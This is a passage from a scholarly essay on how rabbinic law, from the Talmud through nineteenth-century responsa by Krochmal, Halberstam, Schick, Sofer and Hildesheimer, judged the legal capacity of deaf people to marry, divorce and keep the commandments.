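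Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi who died in 1839, considered the peti closer to the cheresh, so the peti could marry under rabbinic law. He was also asked whether parents could send a mentally disabled child to an institution that served forbidden food. CCAR's *The Mentally Retarded and the Law* reports that he cautiously allowed it, but wanted the parents to bring the child home at bar mitzvah age if he had improved enough. A child who had improved might be obligated to keep the commandments from that age.

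Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem, set a low threshold for how much a person must understand to be obligated to keep the commandments. In his view, someone who has the intelligence of a child and knows that God gave the Torah and that people obey his commandments becomes an adult at thirteen for the purpose of keeping them. Auerbach would still treat him as a minor for the purpose of punishment.

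Farbstein objects that understanding a commandment is not enough. Maimonides exempted the shoteh because he is not responsible for his actions, so a person must be able to weigh a choice before anyone can command him. Farbstein also thinks that a duty makes no sense without a penalty for breaking it, so he rejects Auerbach's separate treatment of punishment. He concludes that a person with an intellectual disability is bound by either all the commandments or none. When Farbstein raised the point about choice with him, Auerbach agreed that Maimonides' words imply it. But Farbstein's test, unlike Auerbach's, could exempt a man who keeps the Sabbath every week because he knows that God commanded it, and the man would then lose the standing of an adult.

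## Deaf tailors and marriage by gesture

More than a century before the rabbis quarrelled over Isaac's state of mind, Menahem Mendel Krochmal was asked how to conduct the wedding of a tailor who neither heard nor spoke, but whose good sense nobody doubted. The question, which Yeshivat Chovevei Torah translates together with Krochmal's answer, came from the tailor's future brother-in-law, probably a rabbi himself. He wrote that the tailor did business with everyone, signed his own name, and could show in the prayer book which prayers belong to weekdays, which to the Sabbath, and what to add on each festival.

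He argued that the tailor was an *ilem*, a mute person who can hear and therefore has full legal capacity. He did not ask Krochmal to change the law about the cheresh. He also proposed a ceremony for a groom who could read. Someone would write out the betrothal formula, "Behold you are betrothed unto me", and the rabbi would show it to the tailor and explain it with gestures. The tailor would then nod.

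Krochmal (1600–1661) was born in Cracow and died in Nikolsburg, in Moravia. Lau notes that Krochmal had looked for ways to let women remarry after their husbands vanished in the massacres of 1648 and 1649, so he knew the harm a strict reading of marriage law could do. He still rejected both proposals. His reasons depend on the weaker form of marriage that the rabbis of the Talmud had created for people like the tailor.

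### A marriage made by the rabbis

In Sefaria's translation of the mishnah in tractate Yevamot, a cheresh who has married a hearing woman may keep or divorce her as he wishes. Because he married her by gesture, he can divorce her the same way. Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Yevamot 14.1* adds that the husband makes his wishes known by signs and hands his wife the get, and that other people use signs to communicate with him.

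The rabbis knew that gestures could express complicated ideas. Lau quotes a fourteenth-century responsum in which Isaac bar Sheshet retells a Talmudic story about Joshua ben Hanania's visit to the emperor. A heretic signalled to Joshua that God had turned his face away from the Jews. Joshua signalled back that God's hand was still stretched over them. The heretic had to admit that he could not read the reply, and the court executed him for conversing in signs before the emperor. Both men could hear, so the story is not evidence about deaf people's minds.

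Even so, the rabbis did not credit a cheresh with the da'at to marry under Torah law. Rami bar Hama asked why they had instituted marriage for the cheresh but not for the shoteh. The answer was that a marriage with a deaf person can last, whereas nobody can live with a shoteh, just as nobody can live in a basket with a snake. A minor boy could wait until he grew up to marry. So could a minor girl, but the rabbis instituted marriage for her because they feared men would take advantage of a girl with no husband.

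None of these answers includes the claim that a cheresh understands what marriage is. He received a form of marriage because he could live with a wife and would never qualify for any other kind.

The rabbis then set terms that would make men willing to marry deaf women, which left the women with fewer protections. Hadran's *Yevamot 113* compares a deaf wife with an underage one, who can leave by refusing her husband, but only until she grows up. A deaf wife would have kept that right for life, and the rabbis did not give it to her because they thought no man would then marry her. For the same reason, they did not entitle her to a *ketubah*, the marriage contract that promises a wife money if her husband divorces her or dies. If a hearing husband chose to write her one, it was valid however large the sum, since he was free to accept a loss to his own property.

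A hearing woman who married a cheresh had no right to a contract either. Someone asked whether women would refuse to marry deaf men as a result, and was told that women want to marry more than men do. If he later recovered his hearing and speech, she still had no claim on him under the old marriage, and she received a contract only if he decided to keep her as his wife.

Rav Malkiyyu found a way around this for a deaf neighbour. He arranged a wife for the man and wrote her a contract, which the law did not require, for four hundred zuz payable from the neighbour's property. Rava praised his wisdom and explained that if the man had wanted a maidservant, the rabbis would have bought him one, and a wife would both serve him and be his wife.

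### When the weaker marriage meets Torah law

A marriage that is valid only under rabbinic law causes little trouble until it conflicts with a claim under Torah law. The mishnah discusses several such cases involving levirate marriage, in which a childless man's brother marries the widow instead of freeing her through halitza. In one, a deaf man and his hearing brother are married to two unrelated hearing women, and the hearing brother dies. The deaf brother cannot perform halitza, so he marries the widow. He may never divorce her, because her tie to him came from her full marriage to his brother, and his gestures cannot undo it.

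The outcome is worse if the two wives are sisters. When the hearing brother dies, the deaf man must divorce his own wife, because her sister's claim on him comes from Torah law and outranks his rabbinic marriage. He may not marry the widow either, since she is now his former wife's sister, and he cannot free her by halitza, so she remains tied to him.

Krochmal was concerned with another conflict. If a hearing man betroths a deaf man's wife, the betrothal takes effect, and she is then married to the deaf man under rabbinic law and to the hearing man under Torah law. If she goes on living with the deaf man, she is committing adultery against the hearing man until he gives her a get.

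Authorities disagreed about whether she may return to her deaf husband after that get. Maimonides allowed it in his laws of marriage (Hebrew text on Sefaria). Abraham ben David of Posquières, whose criticisms accompany the code, called this a mistake because people would assume that the deaf husband had divorced her before the second man married her. The deaf husband would then appear to be breaking the rule that a man may not take back a wife he has divorced once she has married someone else.

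The rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud had already asked whether she could return. They answered with a tradition that applies this ban to a wife whom a deaf man had divorced. Maimonides' ruling concerns a wife whose deaf husband never divorced her, so it need not contradict the tradition. Maimonides' critic objected because of appearances, and one of Krochmal's later objections had the same basis.

The Jerusalem Talmud also limits the rule that a deaf man can divorce his wife by gesture to cases where he betrothed her by giving her something of value. If he betrothed her by intercourse, another method under Torah law, his betrothal counts as an act but his divorce does not. On this view, the marriage is full and he can never end it.

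### Early doubts about the rule

Some early sages did not accept that a cheresh lacks da'at. The Tosefta records their opinions in a passage on terumah translated by Yeshivat Chovevei Torah. Rabbi Judah held that terumah separated by a cheresh is valid. He cited the sons of Yohanan ben Gudgada, who were deaf and did not speak, and handled all the ritually pure food in Jerusalem. In Lau's translation they were "responsible for" it, which would make them supervisors.

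According to the encyclopedia entry *Johanan ben Gudgada*, their father was in charge of closing the Temple gates, and all his life he ate his food in the state of purity required for sacred food. His daughter's sons, who could hear but not speak, studied in Judah the Patriarch's academy. When Judah prayed for them and they were healed, they turned out to know the whole Torah. The law already counted them as competent because they could hear, but the story suggests that a silent student might know a great deal without anyone noticing.

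Rabbi Judah's colleagues rejected his evidence. They replied that handling pure food does not require legal thought, so even a shoteh or a minor can do it, whereas terumah does require thought. That answer is fair on the law but much weaker on the facts. Keeping a city's food pure takes constant care, and it is hard to believe that anyone would have left the job to a shoteh or a small child. The sons' work was good evidence that they understood what they were doing, even if the rules of purity did not require it.

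Rabbi Eleazar, who would not have given the traveller's purse to a cheresh to carry, applied the same doubt to terumah. If a cheresh separates it, nobody may treat the grain as ordinary food again. In the version Lau quotes, Eleazar proposed that a court appoint a trustee to separate terumah for the cheresh.

Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel defined a cheresh more narrowly, as someone deaf from the start. A person who became deaf later can write down his wishes, and others carry them out. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah considers whether Rabban Simeon saw deafness from birth as a sign of a mental defect, but finds it more likely that he had education in mind, since someone who once heard has had the chance to learn. If so, his view was close to Hagiz's, that a deaf person knows less only because nobody can teach him by talking.

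Rav Ashi, one of the last great rabbis of the Talmud, later asked what Rabbi Eleazar had doubted. Perhaps Eleazar was sure that a deaf person's mind is weak and assumed that it stays the same from day to day, but did not know whether it is also unclear. Or perhaps he was sure that it is both weak and unclear, and thought that a deaf person is competent at some times and a shoteh at others.

The answer matters when a deaf man wants to divorce. If his mind never changes, he is as competent at the divorce as he was at the wedding, so his get can undo whatever his betrothal did. If his mind is sometimes clear and sometimes not, he may have been competent when he married but not when he gave the get. His betrothal might then still bind his wife, and she could never be sure she was free. The rabbis left the question undecided.

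Both of Rav Ashi's possibilities assume a weak mind, so neither fits a man like Krochmal's tailor. But Rav Ashi does treat the legal status of a cheresh as a question about how the cheresh thinks.

### Can a deaf man write his own divorce?

The rabbis came closest to judging a deaf person by his abilities when they discussed Rav Kahana's ruling that others may write a get if a cheresh asks for one in writing. According to Hadran's *Gittin 71*, Rav Joseph thought the ruling unnecessary because a mishnah already lets a husband who has lost his speech order a get by nodding. A court first tests him three times to see whether he answers yes and no correctly. One suggestion was to ask him about out-of-season fruit.

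Rabbi Zeira pointed out that the husband in that mishnah can hear, so he is already competent and the court only has to find out what he wants. Rav Kahana was speaking of a man who neither hears nor speaks, and his ruling was new because it accepted such a man's writing.

Rabbi Zeira objected that a mute man is exempt from the penalty for refusing to testify because he cannot speak, yet if writing were as good as speech, he could write his testimony. Abaye answered that testimony is a special case, because the Torah requires it to come from the witnesses' mouths.

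An older source posed a more serious problem for Rav Kahana's view, because it says that a court follows a deaf man's signals, lip movements and handwriting when he trades in movable goods, but not when he divorces. The rabbis reconciled the two by citing Simeon ben Gamaliel, who applied this restriction only to people deaf from the start. On that reading, a man who could write before he lost his hearing may still order a get.

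This raised a new problem. A man deaf from the start can divorce his wife by gesture, so it is odd that his handwriting is not enough. The answer was that the source concerns a wife who came to him as his hearing brother's widow. As in the levirate cases, her marriage began under Torah law, so he cannot end it.

Rabbi Yohanan then reported that Simeon ben Gamaliel's colleagues disagreed with him. Abaye found the majority's view in the mishnah that says a husband who becomes a cheresh after his wedding may "never" divorce. Abaye took the word to mean that such a husband may not divorce even if he can write. Rav Papa said that, without Rabbi Yohanan's report, he would have accepted a written order from him and taken "never" to mean that gestures are not enough "even though I see that he is sharp".

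A clever husband who can only gesture therefore cannot divorce his wife under either explanation. The two differ over whether writing would be enough, and the majority held that it would not. Dafyomi.co.il cites another early source to the same effect, from the next page of the Talmud, which requires the scribe and the witnesses to hear the husband's own voice. The rabbis took this as a rejection of Rav Kahana's ruling.

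Maimonides followed the majority in rejecting a deaf husband's writing, but he let the court act on the nods or written order of a husband who had lost only his speech, once it had checked that the man was of sound mind. Writing can therefore show what a man wants if he is known to be competent, but a cheresh cannot use it to prove his competence.

A man who was born deaf and married by gesture can also divorce by gesture. Strangely, a man who grew up hearing, learned to read and write, married in the ordinary way and then lost his hearing and speech can never divorce unless he recovers. This is because his marriage is stronger than the first man's and he is no longer competent to end it.

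### Krochmal's answer

Krochmal knew the tailor and accepted that he was very intelligent. But a mute person is someone who hears but does not speak, and the tailor neither heard nor spoke, so he was a cheresh. In Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's translation of the ruling, "we do not differentiate between the chereshim".

He cited the Talmud and the codes for the definition of a mute person. To show how a deaf man should marry, he described what he had seen his teachers do. The groom goes to the wedding canopy with a brother or another relative who grew up with him and knows his gestures. The relative explains the betrothal to him by signs, and the groom puts the ring on the bride's finger.

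Krochmal had watched a deaf man marry this way in Cracow. The man was also a tailor, and he sold the clothes he made. He often sued people in the rabbinical court, and sometimes others sued him. Many people in the community could follow his gestures, because he was very clever and understood things quickly. Even so, he had his brother at his side when he married, to explain the betrothal.

Yeshivat Chovevei Torah notes that his lawsuits went beyond what the law strictly allowed, and suggests that outside ritual matters he had real rights in practice. The rules of trade, which All Daf's *Transactions of Deaf People* quotes from Caro's code, may explain part of this. A man who may sell coats by gesture needs a way to make customers pay. To settle such disputes, the court almost certainly had to decide what he had agreed to and understood. Krochmal would not allow much the same inquiry at a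 wedding.

Krochmal also had a practical objection to the written formula. If people saw a groom known for his intelligence marry in this unusual way, with a text he could read, they would think the marriage valid under Torah law. If a hearing man later betrothed the tailor's wife, they would tell her that his betrothal was void and that she needed no get from him, when in fact she would be his wife under Torah law.

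The danger was serious but unlikely, since the wife would first have to accept betrothal from another man. If she did and nobody required a get, she might live in adultery for years without knowing it, and the status of her later children would be in question. Krochmal also assumes that the tailor's marriage was the weaker kind. If an intelligent deaf man could marry under Torah law, the onlookers would be right. So the argument supports the choice of ceremony but cannot show that the tailor belonged in the class.

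The rabbi could have prevented the mistake more gently by announcing at the wedding that the marriage was a rabbinic one, or by writing this into the contract, and still let the tailor read the formula. Krochmal preferred that the groom marry as every other deaf man did. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah finds "something profoundly sad" in this, since the tailor had to act less competent than he was so that nobody would question the rule. Lau thinks the responsum shows the perplexity of rabbis who knew intelligent deaf people but found no way for the law to recognize their intelligence. Lau was responding to a couple who had encountered a separate ceremony of this kind in modern Israel.

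### Is one rule for everyone better?

One good reason for a single rule is that other people need to know who is married. The Cleves affair shows what can happen when a divorce depends on a court's opinion of a man's mind. If each deaf bridegroom's status had depended on how clever he seemed, two courts could have disagreed about the same man, leaving his wife with conflicting rulings on her marriage.

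Recognizing the tailor's legal capacity only in part could have been the worst outcome for his wife. If one court decided that he was intelligent enough to marry under Torah law, and another later decided that he could not give a valid get because the Talmud rejects even a sharp man's written order, she would be bound to him for life. The rabbinic marriage was humiliating, but he could at least end it by gesture, as he had begun it.

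The convenience of avoiding individual tests is a weaker reason, because courts already tested husbands who had lost their speech and judged whether children understood business well enough to trade. The Cracow judges could draw on years of dealings with their tailor. Examining a deaf groom who could read would have been easier than many inquiries rabbis undertook, including the one into Isaac's fears.

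Clear boundaries had also helped people whose mental competence was in question, such as the slow-witted man whose legal capacity Joseph Colon protected. Krochmal also kept to a boundary that anyone could apply, but it counted against the tailor. The brother-in-law could hope to help him only by classifying him under a different term, which did not fit him.

The harm done by the rule also depends on how many people it misjudges. Krochmal mentions two clever deaf men, both tailors, and Hagiz knew another in Jerusalem. These are only the cases that rabbis happened to record. In 1620, when Krochmal was about twenty, Juan Pablo Bonet published a method in Madrid for teaching deaf children to speak with the help of a manual alphabet. Krochmal does not mention such teaching in his responsum, and he had no reason to think that most deaf people could learn what the tailor had learned.

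Krochmal followed the codes, under which the marriage of a cheresh is rabbinic and a hearing man's later betrothal takes full effect. He might instead have relied on Rabbi Eleazar's doubt and treated the tailor's status as uncertain. If the tailor was possibly competent, his marriage was possibly valid under Torah law, and a careful court would have required a get from both him and any man who later betrothed his wife. That would have dealt with the danger Krochmal feared. It would have left the wife at risk only if the tailor was lucid at some times and not at others, as in Rav Ashi's second possibility, and a man who ran a steady business gave little sign of that.

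## Rulings on pupils of the first schools for the deaf

Krochmal, who died in Nikolsburg in 1661, ruled that even a very clever deaf man is a cheresh. In 1844 the businessman Hirsch Kollisch founded a school for deaf Jewish children in the same town. The school moved to Vienna in 1852, and within a decade rabbis had to decide whether Krochmal's ruling applied to its graduates.

### What the pupils learned

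Teachers had shown much earlier that deaf people could learn to speak. As Lau recounts, the Spanish monk Pedro Ponce de León taught deaf children of noble families in the sixteenth century. The children first wrote the name of an object placed in front of them, and later practised saying it aloud. The Abbé Charles-Michel de l'Épée taught through signs in Paris in the mid-eighteenth century. Emperor Joseph II visited his school and sent a priest to train there. In 1779 the priest opened Austria's first school for the deaf, in Vienna.

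Few Jewish children attended such schools. According to Yeshivat Chovevei Torah, this changed with Kollisch's school, the Austrian Institute for the Israelite Deaf and Dumb. Similar Jewish schools followed in England in 1865, Germany in 1873 and Hungary in 1876.

Judah Leibush Brach, a rabbi who served several communities in northern Hungary, visited the Vienna school and met its director, Joel Deutsch. He described the education there in a letter translated by Yeshivat Chovevei Torah. The pupils learned to read and write Hebrew and German, studied religion and learned to pray. By the time they left, they could follow almost everything people said to them by lip-reading. They also spoke, and although their speech was sometimes extremely hard to understand, a listener who made the effort could tell what they were saying and what they wanted.

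The clever tailors whom Krochmal and Hagiz knew had communicated by gesture, so they clearly fitted the Mishnah's definition of a cheresh as someone who neither hears nor speaks. The schools' graduates could speak to some extent, although most had been deaf from birth. There were also too many of them for rabbis to treat as curiosities. Brach wrote on behalf of a graduate who wanted to marry a hearing woman, and also asked about divorce, halitza, slaughter, testimony and business.

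### Brach's pamphlet

Brach first came across the question in *Ben-Chananja*, a German-language periodical edited by the Hungarian rabbi Leopold Löw. One rabbi had asked there whether a graduate was still a cheresh, and another, in Moravia, had answered that graduates had the same standing as everyone else. As Lau explains, Löw himself argued that rabbis no longer had to follow the *Shulhan Arukh* in matters of marriage and divorce. He pointed out that they already departed from it in other ways, such as holding weddings inside the synagogue instead of under the open sky.

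Alarmed, Brach replied that where to hold a wedding is only a custom, which may change with the times, whereas a mistake about who is married can lead people into forbidden relationships. But he was just as critical of rabbis who refused to reconsider the graduates' standing on the grounds that this would make "a new Torah". He wrote that they too had given no reason from the sources.

Brach first looked for a reason in the graduates' intelligence. Bartenura seemed to say that the deaf lack understanding because they cannot learn anything. If so, the graduates, who had learned two languages, had proved that the rule did not apply to them. Brach dropped this argument because the eighteenth-century commentator Joseph Teomim had already raised the case of an obviously intelligent deaf man, and the law still classed such a man as a cheresh. He turned instead to Maimonides' explanation that deaf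 people are mute because they have never heard speech. The graduates had overcome their muteness, so they were no longer people who neither hear nor speak.

Brach then ruled on each area of law. Graduates could count towards a minyan, and people could eat meat slaughtered by those trained in the work, even if nobody had watched them. They could testify where the court did not need to question witnesses closely. A graduate's marriage was valid under Torah law, and so was his divorce, provided he wrote the get himself. Brach was unsure only about halitza, perhaps because the brother-in-law has to recite verses aloud.

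He sent all this to Chaim Halberstam (1793–1876), the Hasidic leader and legal authority of Sanz in Galicia, and waited a long time for the reply, which came in February 1861. Brach printed it in his pamphlet *Melekhet Cheresh* (Vienna, 1864). The title means "The Work of the Deaf" and is also a pun, since the Hebrew words for "deaf" and "craftsman" have the same consonants.

A second book titled *Melekhet Cheresh*, published by Ezekiel Chafetz in Vilna in 1875, contains sample marriage contracts for deaf couples, which Lau cites. Chafetz wrote that the rabbi at such a wedding should say the blessing over the wine as usual but leave God's name out of the betrothal blessing. Isaac Herzog, a twentieth-century chief rabbi of Israel, mentioned five authorities listed at the end of a book called *Melekhet Cheresh*, which Yeshivat Chovevei Torah takes to be Chafetz's. According to Herzog, some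 of the five gave graduates full standing, some were unsure, and only a minority still classed them as chereshim in every respect.

### Halberstam: halting speech is enough

Halberstam's ruling is in his collection *Divrei Chaim* (Even ha-Ezer 2:72). He first argued that a deaf man's intelligence and skill in writing make no difference, even if he grew up hearing, because the Talmud had rejected Rav Kahana's view that a deaf man can order a get in writing. In Lau's translation, "not all the winds in the world" could alter that decision.

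But he added that if the graduates "can speak a little, even if only inarticulately", they are like *pikchim*, people of full capacity (translation from Sefaria's *The Status of the Deaf in Jewish Law*). Their deafness did not matter, because the law has always treated a deaf person who speaks as competent.

Halberstam supported this by citing Maimonides, who had written that nobody can speak without hearing. Halberstam reasoned that if the graduates spoke, they must hear a little. Some of them probably did, since many deaf people have some hearing, but the general claim is wrong. The pupils had learned speech by sight and through a great deal of drill, which Maimonides had not known was possible. Halberstam may have wanted the extra argument because older authorities such as Rashi assumed that a deaf person who speaks must once have heard, which was not true of someone born deaf who learned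 to talk at school.

The ruling does not depend on this argument, because Halberstam added that a person who speaks but does not hear is competent in any case. The mishnah in Terumot supports him, since its only test for a deaf person is whether he can speak.

Halberstam was lenient about how clear the speech had to be. Solomon David Eybeschutz, a Galician authority who died about thirty years before the Nikolsburg school opened, had considered the case of a deaf man who moved his lips and made sounds that his acquaintances could follow. In a passage that Lau quotes, Eybeschutz ruled that the sounds were an echo and not speech, and that the man was legally a shoteh. Jewish Press' *Viewing Competency* presents the two rulings as opposite answers to the same question. This is roughly right, but Eybeschutz's man could communicate only with people who were used to him, while Brach had assured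 Halberstam that any listener could understand the graduates with some effort.

Lau sums up Halberstam's position as confining the category of cheresh to people who cannot communicate at all. This overstates the position, because Halberstam expressly refused to count writing. Brach had first asked whether the graduates understood, but Halberstam's ruling depended on whether they could speak. Under it, a graduate who mumbled a few sentences could marry under Torah law, while a classmate who wrote beautifully but never managed to speak could not.

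This limit also made the ruling acceptable. Halberstam could rule that a graduate who spoke was not a cheresh without saying that the rabbis of the Talmud or Krochmal had misjudged anyone. The tailor was still a cheresh under this ruling because he did not speak.

### Schick: the teacher's mind

Moses Schick (1807–1879), known as Maharam Schick, was one of the leading rabbis of Hungary. His responsum on graduates of the schools for the deaf (Even ha-Ezer 79) is the best-known argument against giving them full standing. According to Yehuda Sahala, a rabbi in Tel Aviv who surveys the rulings in a Hebrew article, Schick first conceded that nobody in the Talmud's time could teach deaf people to speak. The sages were describing the deaf people they knew, so their definition of the cheresh could not settle the case of the graduates.

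Schick looked for guidance in Rav Kahana's ruling instead. The Talmud limits that ruling to a man who could hear when he was young, so even Rav Kahana, who thought most highly of a deaf man's writing, would not have accepted it from someone born deaf. Schick concluded that speech learned at school would not help such a person either.

This is hard to reconcile with his concession. People born deaf in Rav Kahana's time had no schools. If the Talmud's definition does not cover the graduates for that reason, it is not clear why Rav Kahana's limit should apply to them.

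Later rabbis remembered Schick's explanation for the limit. Elisha Anchelovich, an Israeli rabbi who argues that deaf people who sign are fully competent, quotes it in Hebrew. Schick wrote that when someone born deaf communicates in writing, it is "merely the act of a monkey". In his view, the person acts from habit and teaching, without choice or free understanding of his own.

Schick also compared the graduates to a child or shoteh who writes a get while a competent adult stands over him. In his view, it is as if the teacher were always beside the pupil, so the understanding others see in the pupil is really the teacher's. This could help with some acts, but not with divorce. As Sahala explains, Schick thought that marriage and divorce, unlike ordinary property dealings, affect a person's whole life and require a broad grasp of life that the graduates lacked.

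Schick's conclusion was more cautious than the remark about monkeys suggests. In the passage that Lau translates, he wrote that a deaf person who has learned to speak at school "remains in doubtful category". In Schick's view, such a person is at the very least not fully of sound mind. He may not count towards a minyan or perform a commandment on behalf of others, and others may not eat meat from an animal he has slaughtered.

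Sahala describes this as a middle position in which graduates lack capacity for marriage and divorce but have it for other purposes. Schick's list does not support this description, because it includes prayer and slaughter. Refusing to count a graduate in a minyan is also stricter than a doubt requires. The quorum is a matter of rabbinic law, as Yeshivat Chovevei Torah notes, and rabbis normally resolve doubts about rabbinic law leniently.

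### Can training explain it?

Schick had some reason for his suspicion, since people can learn to give the right answer without understanding the question. A rabbinical court had once been misled in this way, in Heilpern's case of the man whose wife had taught him to say "yes" to a divorce. A rabbi visiting a school might likewise see only pupils who had rehearsed their answers, and he could not easily tell.

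But a rehearsed answer works only for the question it was rehearsed for. If the court had asked Heilpern's man whether he wanted to stay married, he would presumably have said "yes" again. To find out whether a person understands, one can reword the question, ask about something his teacher could not have foreseen, or tell him something false and see whether he objects. The Talmud's test for a husband who had lost his speech already worked this way. It included a question about which fruit was out of season, and nobody can memorise the answer because it changes during the year.

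By that standard, Brach's account already raised a problem for Schick's position. The graduates understood what strangers said and asked for what they wanted, and one had decided to marry. A teacher can drill a pupil in the words for "bread" and "please", but the pupil has to recognize for himself when he is hungry and decide whom to ask.

The fact that deaf pupils learned their speech from a teacher also proves very little. Hearing children learn to talk by copying adults and learn prayer and law from teachers, yet nobody concludes that a hearing man's prayers express his teacher's mind. Deaf pupils needed a more laborious method because speech is hard to learn without hearing it, but that difficulty doesn't show what they could do with speech afterwards.

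The comparison with the supervised writer of a get has a further problem. Rav Huna required the adult to be present during the writing, but a teacher does not stay with his pupils for life. If Schick meant that the teacher's instructions were enough even after he had gone, he was closer to the Tosafists. But in their view, the child supplies the intention with his own mind.

Anchelovich suggests that by "free understanding" Schick meant the ability to act responsibly, which people acquire by dealing with others every day, and which an isolated deaf person might lack however clever he was. Schick cannot have meant that a pupil's writing was meaningless, because a person who writes down what he wants is plainly revealing a wish. This reading fits Schick's special concern about marriage. It would also let a court examine his objection by asking how a graduate had managed his work, his money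 and his promises since leaving school. Anchelovich thinks that nobody should apply Schick's ruling now that deaf people have that daily contact.

The law does not require other bridegrooms to understand much about life. Heilpern upheld the marriage of the man who could not count and did not know what a get was, because the man understood that people acquire things with money. It is difficult to see why a graduate who could read two languages should have needed to understand more.

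### Sofer: a doubt and a place at school

In the autumn of 1884, Simcha Bunim Sofer (1842–1906), the rabbi of Pressburg, answered a letter from another rabbi, Mordechai Horowitz, about Horowitz's son. The boy had talked clearly until he was two and a half, when a serious two-month illness left him unable to hear or speak. None of his doctors' treatments had worked, and the only remaining hope was a school for the deaf in Pest or Vienna. But religious reformers supervised those schools, so he would eat meat there that Orthodox Jews considered forbidden.

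Horowitz assumed that once his son could speak, pray and do business, he would have to keep the commandments like any other Jew. Sofer replied in his responsum (*Shevet Sofer*, Even ha-Ezer 21, translated by Yeshivat Chovevei Torah) that this was not at all obvious. Krochmal had made no exception for a tailor who knew his prayers, and the Talmud said that a husband who becomes a cheresh may "never" divorce, even if he is sharp.

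Speech learned at school was new, and Sofer saw two ways to regard it. It might be mere *ma'aseh oman*, the product of a craftsman's skill, in which case the pupil's halting words came from habit and were no better than his gestures. Or the pupil might have become a pikeach, like the cheresh in the Mishnah who recovers.

Sofer then told a story about his father, Abraham Samuel Benjamin Sofer (1815–1871), known as the *Ketav Sofer* after his book. When his father was in Vienna, the teachers at the school for the deaf invited him to see their work, which Sofer again called *ma'aseh oman*, this time adding "wonderful". His father was astonished and began to wonder whether the pupils had full understanding and were bound by the commandments. Sofer seemed to recall that his father asked the teachers to get tefillin for them.

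In this account, his father had not worked out a legal argument and did not use Halberstam's point about speech. He had seen pupils learning and thought that they might have da'at. But the account is a son's recollection, written down at least thirteen years after the event, and even in it his father remained in doubt. The request for tefillin does not show that he had resolved that doubt, because tefillin are a commandment of the Torah, and someone who may be obligated to keep such a commandment should keep it to be safe.

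Sofer added that he had since heard of Schick's responsum, which concluded that an educated deaf person's legal status remains in doubt and that people must be as strict with him as before in matters such as slaughter and the minyan. Sofer did not take the question further. The result was unfair to the pupils, who had to keep the commandments because they might be obligated, but could not count toward a minyan or perform a commandment on someone else's behalf because they might not be.

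Sofer could answer the father's question clearly without settling the doubt. He ruled that Horowitz could send the boy whether or not school would make him a pikeach. If it would, the boy would owe the commandments for the rest of his life, and that was worth some forbidden meals. Sofer would even have allowed someone to feed him such food directly for this purpose. If school would not change his status, he would never owe the commandments, so there was no reason to fear that the food would dull a heart that would one day have to serve God.

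His grandfather Moses Sofer had been much more hesitant about sending a mentally disabled child to an institution with forbidden food. The grandson wrote that he had found "a solution" for deaf children, and hoped that God would grant the boy knowledge and understanding. He therefore probably believed that the schools produced more than clever tricks.

### Hildesheimer: what the teachers reported

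Two years later Esriel Hildesheimer (1820–1899), founder of the Orthodox rabbinical seminary in Berlin, addressed the question in a series of newspaper articles. A Hebrew version appears among his responsa (2:58). He wrote against German rabbis who held that education made no legal difference. He divided the authorities into those who gave graduates full standing, such as Halberstam, those who gave them none, and those who were in doubt, such as Schick.

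Some of the strict rulings were older than the Jewish schools. In a passage from his 1830 collection *Sha'ar ha-Zekenim*, quoted by Anchelovich, Abraham Benjamin Hamburg dismissed the new practice of training deaf people to understand signs. He argued that only Rabbi Eleazar had thought a cheresh might have some understanding, and that the majority had disagreed. Since they denied legal capacity even to deaf people who could write and gesture, he reasoned, a little more training would not have changed their position.

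Another collection from the period, *Zekher Simcha*, compared the pupils with minors. A boy who is one day short of thirteen may understand the Mishnah very well, but he is still a minor. The law must therefore mean something other than everyday understanding by da'at, so how much the pupils have learned is irrelevant. This is a better argument than Schick's because it does not depend on denying what the pupils could do. Its weakness is that the boy has to wait only one day. A fixed age is a tolerable way of deciding when children are ready to take on the commandments, since nearly all of them will reach it, but an educated deaf man of forty will not gain legal capacity by growing older.

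Hildesheimer thought the whole dispute depended on the factual question of whether a deaf person's intellect was damaged or was normal and only buried, like "a hidden treasure." If it was damaged, training might cover up the defect without removing it, as Schick supposed, but a normal intellect would mean that the pupils' speech showed real understanding, as it appeared to.

Hildesheimer cited people who taught the deaf. Victor August Jäger, who wrote a guide to their education in the 1830s, had listed what a person needs to acquire spoken language: a mind able to learn it, organs to produce it, senses that can take in its forms, and some means of communicating with others. Jäger concluded that deaf people have all of these. Johann Eichinger, the director of a school in Linz, said that their intellect is as strong as anyone's but harder to awaken and develop. According to the Jewish Press,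 Hildesheimer also cited Deutsch, one of whose pupils wrote articles for newspapers. Deutsch doubted whether anyone with all five senses could express himself more cleverly than this pupil.

All three witnesses had devoted themselves to educating the deaf, so they were not neutral, and a school's director has reason to praise his pupils. Jäger and Eichinger also offered conclusions rather than results that a reader could check. Deutsch's example is much stronger, because anyone could read the articles. Someone who writes for newspapers has to say something new about matters his old teacher never mentioned, and he cannot do that by imitation. One such pupil refutes the claim that schooling can only teach a deaf person to reproduce his teacher's thinking, though he does not show that most deaf people can write like that.

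Hildesheimer therefore wrote that the facts contradicted Schick, and he sided with Brach and Halberstam. His best evidence was a deaf man's published articles, a kind of evidence Halberstam would not have accepted, since under the Talmud a deaf man cannot establish his competence in writing. The articles could show that the pupils' minds were sound, but the pupils' legal standing still depended on their speech.

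Hildesheimer was also careful not to accuse the sages of a mistake. In the passages that Lau translates, he agreed that science cannot undercut their tradition. He was only asking what they had meant, and he suggested that they had in mind deaf people who never got the chance to use their intelligence. The older German rulings had followed the medical opinion of their day, which doctors had since abandoned. He wrote that nobody should decide outright that education makes no difference, and that where a deaf person had already acted, the matter needed more study before anyone relied on the strict rabbis. For example, if a graduate had betrothed a woman, the strict view was that she was not his wife under Torah law, and Hildesheimer was warning courts not to act on that view.

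Anchelovich quotes one opponent, Moshe Leib Engel, whose argument appears in Hildesheimer's responsum. Rashi had written that the rabbis took the incapacity of the cheresh as established, and Engel understood this to mean that it was a law Moses received at Sinai. If so, no school could change it. Hildesheimer answered that, according to Maimonides, the sages never disagreed about such laws, but they had disagreed about this one, since Rabbi Eleazar was unsure whether a cheresh lacks understanding.

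Malkiel Tannenbaum, a rabbi in Poland, made the same claim as Engel for a different reason. He could not accept that the sages had ruled as they did simply because they did not know that deaf people could learn to speak. The law must therefore have come from Sinai, he wrote, and it applies to all deaf people because it does not distinguish between the taught and the untaught. He was arguing from an unwelcome consequence, that the sages had been mistaken, but Hildesheimer had already shown how to avoid it. If the sages were speaking only of untaught deaf people, their ruling contained no mistake about deaf people who had been taught.

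### Cured or discovered?

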